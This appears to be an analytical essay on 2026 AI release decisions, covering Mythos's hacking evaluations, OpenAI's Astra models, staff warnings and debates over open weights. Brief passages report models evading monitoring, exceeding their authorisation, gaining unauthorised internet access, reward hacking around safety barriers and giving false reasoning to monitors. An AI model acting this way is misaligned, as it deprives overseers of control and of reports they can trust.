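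The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell whether well-defended ones were at risk. This danger is real but narrower than much of the press coverage suggested. In May, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded the institute's forecast of progress.

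*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines the accusation and separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had found the two models equal were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or using tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

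Epoch was less sure of the advance in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also spent heavily on the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch concluded that the hacking ability was not just hype, and that the advance in discovery was mainly fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

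### Counting the flaws

Mozilla had good reason to report accurately on its own browser, Firefox. It fixed 271 flaws that it had found with Mythos Preview, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). Anthropic says this was more than ten times the number that Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a widely used program for transferring data that volunteers maintain. Other AI tools had already checked the code, and Mythos Preview's five reports yielded one minor flaw. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

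Anthropic's own totals are harder to assess. In its 22 May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Separately, it had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the findings from that scan that the model rated as serious. About 91 per cent were real flaws, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

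In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck audited Anthropic's public list about five months after the launch. The list had 2,736 entries, out of some 26,000 claimed findings. Where both ratings were available, the model had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, while its list showed 202.

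Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of its findings were real, because the list contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than repaired ones (202). This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 247 make up 9 per cent of the list and most of the rest were waiting for a maintainer to act. Anthropic's figure is about right if nearly all the waiting reports are sound, but if they turn out like the ones already settled, fewer than half are. Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger, because maintainers disagreed with the model in one direction and by a wide margin.

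### The release in June

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch rated modestly better at hacking than the model Anthropic had withheld. It released Claude Fable 5, which Willison also counts as a Mythos-class model, at the same time. By autumn he was using a later version of Fable to build ordinary mapping software.

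Eighteen days is a short time to solve a problem that no company had solved. The dates do not prove bad faith, because Anthropic had been working on safeguards since at least April and had said in May that release was near. But an outsider would still want to know what the safeguards could stop in June that they could not stop in May.

The safeguards had real effects. In July they blocked Hugging Face from using Anthropic's models to investigate the attack on its own systems, and refusing a victim's legitimate request is unlikely to impress customers. By October security professionals could apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access with fewer refusals. Release followed safeguards in roughly the order that Anthropic had announced, though the timing also suited a company preparing to sell shares.

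The head start was short. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, about three months after the Glasswing announcement, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used the model to find new flaws. Anthropic had correctly predicted that others would soon catch up. The value of those three months depends on how many flaws the maintainers repaired in that time, and the repair figures are the least reliable part of Anthropic's record.

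### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company had classed it as the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking risk on OpenAI's own scale, and gave only a small group of testers the full hacking functions. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was also better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought people might one day see it as the start of artificial general intelligence.

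This is consistent with the marketing theory. OpenAI sold the model but withheld one set of functions, and its president compared the product to a turning point in history. But a company sincerely worried about hacking might have done the same, because refusing dangerous requests while serving the rest is a reasonable policy.

OpenAI's decision about the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is harder to explain as advertising. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Customers may be attracted to a model described as too powerful to release, but not to one that does not follow instructions. OpenAI also lost a product while its competitors went on selling theirs.

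On 18 November OpenAI said that it now held models back when it needed more time and required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026). It had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system got limited access to the internet that it was not supposed to have. These measures were costly, but self-interest could still explain them, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier and another incident could have been far more expensive than a delay. The motive would then be fear of liability rather than a wish for publicity.

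### Warnings from staff

If companies invented the danger for publicity, their employees would presumably know. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that executives sounded more worried in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who had not resigned and leads Anthropic's alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), said that Coxon was right. Axios reported both statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested, which makes him a more convincing witness than someone who stayed.

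On 24 November Axios published a longer report, based on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Infobae's summary, many employees no longer believed that their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. As models improved, they had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, even by getting round safety barriers. They also revealed less of their reasoning, and sometimes gave false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models or to keep the strongest ones for internal use.

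The companies replied less dramatically. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Business Today adds that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company said it would stop releasing models.

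The report is strong evidence against a planned campaign, because no marketing department would write what some of the employees said. They accused their own executives of losing touch with the risks and feared that the executives would put profit first, as Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* also recounts. The report is much weaker evidence that the staff are right. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, two dozen sources are a small part of two large companies, and, as Inc. Russia notes, nobody outside can examine an unreleased model to check.

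Other evidence about Anthropic's motives is nearly useless. The company listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, but companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Its shares fell below their initial price on the morning of the Axios report. IBTimes UK reports the two events separately and nothing connects them, so the fall is not evidence that fear fails as marketing.

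People who dismiss the warnings have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that laboratories use to train models, called the fears a distraction, but he also said that society would have to shut the laboratories down if their models proved unsafe.

### How the cases score

| Case | Who paid | What outsiders could check | Did release follow safeguards? | Best reading |
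|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, by an unknown amount, while gaining publicity and large customers | Much of it: the UK institute, Mozilla and Epoch confirmed the hacking ability | Yes, eighteen days after Anthropic called all safeguards inadequate | Real and convenient; exaggerated as to how serious the flaws were |
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions | OpenAI, a little, since it sold the rest of the model | The public can try only the version that refuses | Release and safeguards came together | Convenient, and compatible with real concern |
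| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, which lost a planned release | Very little | No release by late November | Costly to admit |
| Staff warnings about unreleased models | Coxon, who gave up his job; the unnamed sources risked theirs | Almost nothing | Does not apply | Sincere; nobody can yet say whether exaggerated |

The claim that Anthropic invented the danger is wrong, because independent testers found the ability it described. The claim that it exaggerated is partly right. Mythos overrated its own discoveries, and Anthropic's announcement described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, when there is good evidence only for a leap in exploiting them. Some of the exaggeration came from people who repeated the company's figures. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a commentator for telling readers, with little analysis of his own, that Mythos could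 turn a Firefox flaw into a serious attack 72 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 4.6.

Critics of Mythos often cited GPT-2 as a false alarm, and the comparison is fair in one respect. Mint notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and argued then that the world needed time to prepare. But GPT-2's harmlessness has almost no bearing on how dangerous Mythos Preview is, because GPT-2 wrote passable prose while Mythos Preview completes simulated attacks on company networks.

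When a laboratory withholds a model as dangerous and its later release does no harm, that is weaker evidence of a dishonest warning than people suppose, though a long run of false alarms is a good reason for doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful laboratory withholds any model with a 10 per cent chance of doing serious harm. When it later releases one, nothing will happen nine times out of ten. A laboratory that makes up its warnings will see nothing happen every time. An observer who starts at even odds between the two should put the chance that the laboratory is careful at 47 per cent after one harmless release and 37 per cent after five in a row.

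A confirmed warning is also weak evidence of good motives. A company that wanted only publicity would still prefer to issue true warnings, since outsiders expose false ones. The UK institute's results are therefore about as likely whether Anthropic cared only about its share sale or only about security. A better test of Anthropic's motives will come when it has a model it believes is unsafe and a rival is already selling one just as good.

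## Academic researchers' use of open models and their own sharing

When a laboratory keeps a model private, for whatever reason, researchers elsewhere can't download and examine it. How much they lose depends on how many of them work with open weights and how much of that work they could do through a paid service instead. Academics also train their own models and don't always publish them.

### How many papers use open models

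Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or used one to help with writing. This left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a model in the research. About two-fifths used a single family of models, such as versions of GPT, and the rest used several. Researchers who use several families are usually comparing them, so they would include open models whatever they thought of openness. The single-family papers are better evidence of which models researchers choose.

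In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 87.2 per cent of multi-family papers included at least one, so about 72 per cent of all the papers used an open-weight model. GPT's share of single-family papers had fallen from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, made an earlier and cruder count. Of the 6,198 papers it found on arXiv by June 2024 that named a particular model in the title or abstract, 52 per cent named an open one. The rise from 52 to 72 per cent is only a rough guide, because naming a model is not the same as using it.

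The open-weight models that researchers use are increasingly Chinese. Chinese companies developed 60.5 per cent of the open-weight models that single-family papers used in 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for half. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0 per cent of single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6 per cent. After adjusting for date and research area, Dunivin estimated that papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1 per cent chance of using a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent for papers with no visible link to China. Their chances of using an open-weight model from another country were 15.0 and 18.5 per cent respectively.

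Chinese institutions use more open models, but not more open models from elsewhere. Dunivin takes this as evidence against a general turn towards open science, since a commitment to openness should have increased their use of both. This is a good test of the difference between the two groups, but it is less useful for understanding any one researcher. Someone who cares about openness and wants the best open model available would often have picked Qwen in 2026. The country figures also rest on partial data, because Dunivin could identify the authors' country for only 39.5 per cent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

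### The gap in computing

Most academics cannot build such models. Shevlane put the cost of a project like GPT-3 at around $10 million, which a university group would struggle to justify for one paper. Leading models now cost more than ten times that. One academic told him that in 2016 universities and companies were building basically the same systems, though the companies' were larger and worked better. By 2021 there were kinds of research that only companies could do. When the GPT-3 paper won a prize at NeurIPS in 2020, a researcher complained that no academic laboratory could have won for that work.

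Several of the people Shevlane interviewed said this gap had led to a division of labour in which companies build the largest models and academics try to understand what those models can do and why. Academics who accept that role depend on companies for the models they study.

Open weights remove the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it. Just loading Qwen-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, takes about 8 gigabytes of memory, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026). A good laptop has that much. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 2,800 gigabytes at the same rate, which few university departments could spare. A researcher who wants to use the strongest open model will therefore probably rent it from a hosting company. In practice she is using a service, as she would with GPT, though she has more choice of supplier and can keep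 a copy of the weights.

### Scope and depth of access

Shevlane distinguishes the scope of access to a model (who may use it) from the depth of access (what they may do with it). OpenAI did fairly well on scope with GPT-3. Within four months of opening its online service, it had more than 15 universities on a free academic programme, and from November 2021 researchers needed no approval. But the service did not cover China or Russia.

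Researchers learned a lot through this service. They measured GPT-3's mathematics and truthfulness, found that it repeated prejudice against Muslims, and studied why showing it a few examples improved its answers. Outside users also got much better computer code out of it than OpenAI's own staff had. Shevlane concluded that the service was a better platform for research than its critics allowed, but he listed five limits on its depth:

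- Researchers had quotas. One interviewee's student had to decide each month which experiments she could afford before the quota reset. A group on the free programme briefly became OpenAI's third-biggest customer, and the company had to tell them how much they were costing it.
- They could not see the weights or the activations, which are the signals that pass between the model's layers as it works.
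- They could fine-tune the model on new data, but could not change a particular part of it to test what that part does.
- They could not inspect the training data, so they could not tell whether a clever answer was new or copied from the internet.
- They could use only finished versions, and so could not study how an ability emerged during training.

Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as an undergraduate, described an experiment that the second limit rules out. His colleagues at EleutherAI trained a small program to recognise qualities such as rudeness or humour from the activations of a single layer of a language model. The program did better on deeper layers until the last one, where its performance collapsed. The model's final output therefore contained less of this information than the layer just before it, which nobody could have discovered from the text alone.

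OpenAI could have relaxed some of these limits without publishing the weights. Shevlane suggests letting researchers search the training data without downloading it, or offering versions of the model saved at many points during training. He also thinks a laboratory has a selfish reason to treat academics well, because researchers who cannot study a model are more likely to build and publish a copy, which would defeat the restrictions.

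It is less clear how much limits on the most capable models would harm this kind of research. An interviewee whom Shevlane calls Robin thought that people who study the inner workings of models don't need the largest ones, because they still understand so little about the small ones. Another, a language researcher called Frankie, felt that GPT-3 had made some questions about smaller models seem irrelevant. If Robin is right, a laboratory could withhold its strongest model without doing much harm to this research. But if large models work differently inside, findings from small ones may not carry over, and withholding the large ones would do a lot of harm. Researchers need access to both to find out whether they work differently.

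### Why closed models make poor baselines

Researchers also object that nobody can reproduce results obtained with closed models. Anna Rogers (2023) and Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) were among those who questioned whether commercial systems belong in research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out when the objection holds. The table combines that paper's analysis with Shevlane's list of limits.

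| Kind of study | Through a company's service | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing an answer that others can check, such as a mathematical proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring one model's performance | Only if the company keeps that exact version available | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if researchers can also test the model without the company's hidden additions | Yes |
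| Adapting a model to new data | Yes, where the company offers fine-tuning | Yes |
| Examining or altering a model's inner workings | No | Often, though some questions also need the training data or code |
| Tracing how training produced an ability | No, unless the company offers versions from during training | Only if the developer also publishes the data and those versions |

Companies change their models, which causes what Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. On a test of whether a model could recognise prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 per cent. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Governments can also interrupt access. In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline under an export-control order, according to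 Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). Anyone running an experiment on them had to stop.

Commercial services are also difficult to study because they contain more than a language model. A service may add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web, or filter the answer. If it does well at arithmetic, it may be using a calculator. This matters to researchers who want to know what made the model good at arithmetic, though not to those who only want to know how well the product works.

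Services also return too little information for some tests. Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the situation, a researcher would compare the probability it gives to "leaves", which is unusual but possible, with the probability it gives to "water". A service that returns only text doesn't provide those probabilities, and asking the model for them doesn't help because it has no direct access to them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and a rival of the same period that has let users look up the probability of a word they choose. In this respect, academics had deeper access to the best closed models when Shevlane was writing than in 2026.

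Michaelov and colleagues recommend Pythia as one of the most open model families to use, and one of the ten works at EleutherAI, which published it. Their argument doesn't depend on trusting them, since anyone can see that a withdrawn model is unavailable. They also recommend that a paper using a closed model be open to rejection if it doesn't both justify the choice and address these problems. This is more contestable, because it could hurt poorer researchers, for whom a company's free or cheap service may be the easiest option. They reply that an experiment from which nobody can draw reliable conclusions isn't worth doing even if it's cheap, and that hosting companies now rent out open models at low prices.

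### Replies to the reproducibility argument

A laboratory could solve many of the problems researchers have with closed models by changing its service. It could let users specify an exact version, promise to keep that version available for some years, and let researchers use the model without hidden additions. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that offers the necessary guarantees on versions. Giving vetted researchers access to the model's activations would be a bigger concession, because it might help rivals copy the model, but a laboratory that withholds weights only for safety should find this easier to grant than one protecting a commercial secret.

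Public institutions can also give researchers deeper access to models. The US National Science Foundation's National Deep Inference Fabric and a European counterpart run widely used open-weight models on shared computers and let researchers examine their internal states free of charge. Leahy's colleagues could run their experiment on such a system without owning the hardware. These systems could host a withheld model just as well if its developer trusted the operator with the weights, though none of the models that Michaelov and colleagues describe on them is closed.

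Some non-profit groups publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, training code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, and EleutherAI does the same with Pythia. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, wants universities to build leading models this openly. He argues that open weights alone don't let anyone study how training data shape a model's cultural assumptions, or test new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears. He adds that major advances, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from published research that others could build on. This is a stronger argument for publishing papers than for releasing weights, since other groups could build on the transformer after reading about it.

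Fully open models solve the problem of replication only if researchers keep using them. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them and measured how long each model's use stayed above half its peak. This period shrank by about 23 per cent with each later year of release, so a model released four years after another lasts about a third as long. A model's year of release predicted its lifespan better than whether its weights were open. The 23 per cent figure may be somewhat too high, because Trišović could include a recent model only if its use had already peaked, which favours short-lived models, though only five of the 62 models were dropped for lack of a clear peak.

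Open models' short lifespan in research gives academics a greater stake in future releases. A researcher could keep working with the Qwen models of 2026 whatever limits came later, but colleagues and reviewers would soon expect results on something newer. A ban on new open-weight releases would therefore start to affect most research within a couple of years, though it would probably affect people who study how models work inside later.

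### The Open Forum for AI's statement

In September 2026 the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, called for the United States to develop more open models. Its members include representatives of other universities and non-profit organisations, as well as individual fellows from industry and government. The Open Source Initiative leads the forum's policy work, and its *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) gives competition, local control and lower costs as the reasons. The statement asks for "focus, investment, and collaboration from the full breadth of the innovation pipeline", with new partners from industry, universities and government.

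These reasons are economic and do not include replication. They support building open models, which is different from opposing limits on release. A government could fund a large open model for universities and still restrict models above some threshold of danger, although the two policies would conflict if the funded model crossed that threshold.

The members of the Open Forum for AI would benefit from the investment it asks for. The Open Source Initiative reports that their earlier recommendations to the White House, in June 2025, included computing power and open-source software for universities. That submission (Open Forum for AI, 2025) gave as an example a platform built at Carnegie Mellon University, through which students and staff use several language models under the university's control. Carnegie Mellon founded the forum to give "objective expert advice", but it is hard to be objective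 when recommending more spending on institutions like one's own. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, makes a similar case, crediting the growing influence of Chinese models partly to close ties between leading laboratories and universities. Chinese success does suggest that the investment would work, even if the forum's members stand to gain from it.

### What researchers publish themselves

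Coakley and colleagues found that researchers at the leading conferences have become much better at sharing code. No comparable data series appears to exist for trained weights.

In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on models that learn from satellite images and similar data and can be adapted to tasks such as mapping floods or crops. They found that 39 per cent released no weights. About half of these papers, or 19 per cent of the total, had public code, but anyone who wanted the model would have to train it again.

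The figure probably overstates how often researchers kept back a model. Corley and colleagues included papers that only evaluated existing models and so may have had nothing to release. Of the 152 papers, 126 named the data used for training. Even if the other 26 had no model of their own and were all counted among the papers without weights, about a quarter of the 126 still released none. These models were meant for reuse, so it is hard to excuse withholding them on the ground that nobody would want them.

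Researchers may have innocent reasons for not releasing weights. Documenting the files and answering questions takes time, and reviewers may be satisfied with a link to the code. The licence on a set of images may forbid the release of a model trained on them, an author's employer may refuse permission, or a doctoral student may have graduated before the files were ready. A group could also be protecting its lead, and outsiders can't tell these reasons apart. Corley and colleagues therefore ask authors either to release weights under a named licence or to state what prevents them. Crootof had proposed much the same for laboratories that withhold models they consider dangerous.

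Corley and colleagues blame poor coordination in the field rather than any one laboratory, and admit that they have contributed to the gaps themselves. This is modest evidence that they are acting on principle, since the rule they propose would bind their own work, though they would also benefit if everyone else followed it. They also found that sharing model weights would not be enough to make results comparable. Two papers reported scores of 30.1 and 62.2 for the same model on the same test of mapping cashew plantations. Across 252 cases in which at least two papers reported the same kind of test on the same model, the typical difference was 0.1 points, but in 47 cases it was five points or more.

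Corley and colleagues extracted most of their data with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Trišović also used a closed model to decide which papers had actually adopted a language model. Readers can still check any classification against the original article, so these choices are less inconsistent than they look. Corley and colleagues also had five people check a sample of 37 papers and published their code and intermediate results. But once the companies retire those models, nobody will be able to rerun either analysis exactly.

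### Interest and expertise

Because academics need open weights, they have an interest in opposing limits, but they also know better than a regulator or a laboratory which experiments a limit would stop. Others can check their claims by asking what an experiment requires. If the researcher needs a version of the model that doesn't change, a company can promise to keep one available. If she needs activations, a shared public system might provide them with the developer's cooperation. If she needs to study the model's internals in ways that no operator has anticipated, she probably does need the weights, and the limit harms science.

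Her experience is less useful for judging how much the model is misused. A researcher who runs Qwen every day learns a lot about what it can do, but very little about who else runs it or how many of them are criminals.

Researchers who rely on closed models could serve as a comparison group, like the men in Kunda's caffeine experiment. By Dunivin's figures, more than half of the researchers who relied on a single family of models in 2026 chose one whose weights they could not download. A survey could match these researchers by specialty and country with colleagues who use Qwen or Llama, and ask both groups about the same proposed limit. The comparison would be imperfect, since some may have chosen closed models because they already cared less about openness.

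## Company and researcher positions on open weights, 2023 to 2026

No survey of company and researcher positions on open weights appears to exist, but hundreds of companies and many individual researchers have taken public positions since 2023, often by signing letters. Signed letters list names, employers and dates, which is enough to ask what each signatory stood to gain and whether they changed sides when their interests changed.

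### Letters from 2023 and 2024

The non-profit Mozilla published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day before a British government summit on AI safety. Its initial signatories, more than 70 people, accepted that criminals could abuse openly available models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight private control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

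Some signatories had an obvious stake. Yann LeCun worked for Meta, which was publishing its Llama models, and Julien Chaumond was a co-founder of Hugging Face. The journalist Maria Ressa, who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, neither sold models nor ran experiments. Her signature is better evidence that the argument could persuade someone who gained nothing from it, although she also gave up nothing by signing.

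In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to test it for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut it down. Developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled. Opponents still feared that companies would stop publishing weights if they might be held liable for what other people did with them.

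Faculty and students at the University of California signed a letter against the bill, arguing that it would discourage the open releases their research relied on. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, made a similar case in Fortune. She had co-founded World Labs, a company funded by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that was campaigning against the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

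The employees' letter is the most informative of these because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so current staff who signed the letter were contradicting their employers on a matter that affected profits. Former employees risked less. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, made a more definite sacrifice. He gave up his stake in a company that tested AI systems after critics pointed out that it might win business from the law. This indicates that he was not trying to profit from the bill, though he may have done it only to help the bill pass.

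Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

### OpenAI and Meta change course

OpenAI has moved further from openness than any other laboratory. When its founders announced it in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that OpenAI would need to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever thought that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, "for recruitment purposes".

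OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission. The exchange supports OpenAI's claim that Musk had agreed to less openness. It is also unusually direct evidence that openness was partly self-interested, because a founder privately told a colleague what he expected to gain from it. He also believed that everyone should share the benefits of AI even if the science stayed private.

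After releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019, OpenAI published no new language model's weights until August 2025, when it released two models, the larger with about 120 billion parameters. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model that January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) quotes him saying that he wanted the world to build on American AI "based on democratic values". Before the August release, OpenAI's staff trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and reported that it was still weaker than one of the company's closed models.

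OpenAI returned to releasing open weights when competition meant that not doing so would hurt its business, and the models it released were less capable than those it sold. The timing suggests commercial motives, but the testing suggests that the people responsible also took the danger seriously, because a company interested only in market share had little reason to look so hard for a result that would have delayed its product.

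Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Earlier that year he had said in an interview that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and he felt it was irresponsible to release it. He did not say what such a change would look like. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

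Meta kept the weights of its next flagship, Muse Spark, private in April 2026, but published those of Muse Glimmer that August. It may have been following Zuckerberg's stated condition, closing the riskier model and opening the safer one, or it may have had commercial reasons to sell its best product and give away another. Meta could show which explanation is right by publishing the test results that led it to treat the models differently.

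### Reactions to commercial secrecy

Machine learning researchers had objected strongly to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 gave them a chance to object as strongly to commercial secrecy. OpenAI published a technical report of nearly 100 pages but left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work openly in the past.

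Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a company that publishes models, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face told *Nature* that closed models were "dead-ends in science". Both worked for companies that benefit from openness, and their complaints did not lead to a boycott like the one against *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2018. Most researchers kept using OpenAI's products, according to Dunivin's figures for 2023.

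Scientists in another field were better organised in opposing a closed release. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper in Nature on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, without releasing the code. DeepMind wanted to protect the drug-discovery business of a sister company, though it also mentioned biological risks. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal. DeepMind promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months, and did so that November.

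In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and requiring authors to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Its reporters spoke to seven current and former researchers, one of whom called being unable to publish a career killer. This complaint is about commercial secrecy, and it is weak evidence of a principled objection because the researchers' own careers were at stake.

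| Episode | Reason given for the limit | Reaction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Misuse | Essays, press criticism and several copies | OpenAI published the full model after nine months |
| GPT-4's details, 2023 | Mostly competition, partly safety | Individual complaints | Researchers kept using the model |
| AlphaFold 3's code, 2024 | Mostly business, partly safety | A letter with more than 1,000 signatures | Release to academics after six months |
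| SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophic harm | Letters on both sides | The governor's veto |
| DeepMind's papers, 2025 | Competition | Anonymous complaints to a newspaper | No reported change |

The table gives little support to the idea that researchers object only when someone cites safety, since they also objected to the secrecy around GPT-4 and AlphaFold 3. They organised when a decision-maker could still change course, such as a governor deciding whether to sign a bill or a journal that had broken its own rules on sharing code. Nobody had similar power over GPT-4, so the difference between the two kinds of protest may have been more about tactics than principle. But these reactions came from different groups of people, and nobody has traced the same individuals across all five episodes.

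### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led officials in Washington to consider action against Chinese open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' developers. On 24 July, a week after the release, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter against restrictions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X.

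Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among suppliers, and free customers from dependence on one company. The signatories also argue that open weights improve security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because outsiders can find flaws that a closed laboratory would miss. They ask the government to fund computing for startups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions".

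They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control published weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They then compare open models to open-source software, where transparency proved safer than secrecy, but the comparison is weakest on the risks they have conceded. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", without saying what would count as a demonstration.

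The signatories never mention China, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune, though Chinese models had prompted the letter. They defend distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The signatories say unlawful extraction raises legitimate concerns, but they want targeted legal measures instead of sweeping restrictions.

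Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the original version, has the first 25 names. Grouped by main business, they look like this:

| Main business | First signatories | What they gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, computers and cloud services | Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Microsoft | More organisations running models, which need hardware or hosting |
| Publishing models | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection | Freedom to release their own products |
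| Hosting or comparing models | Hugging Face, Arena | More models and more visitors |
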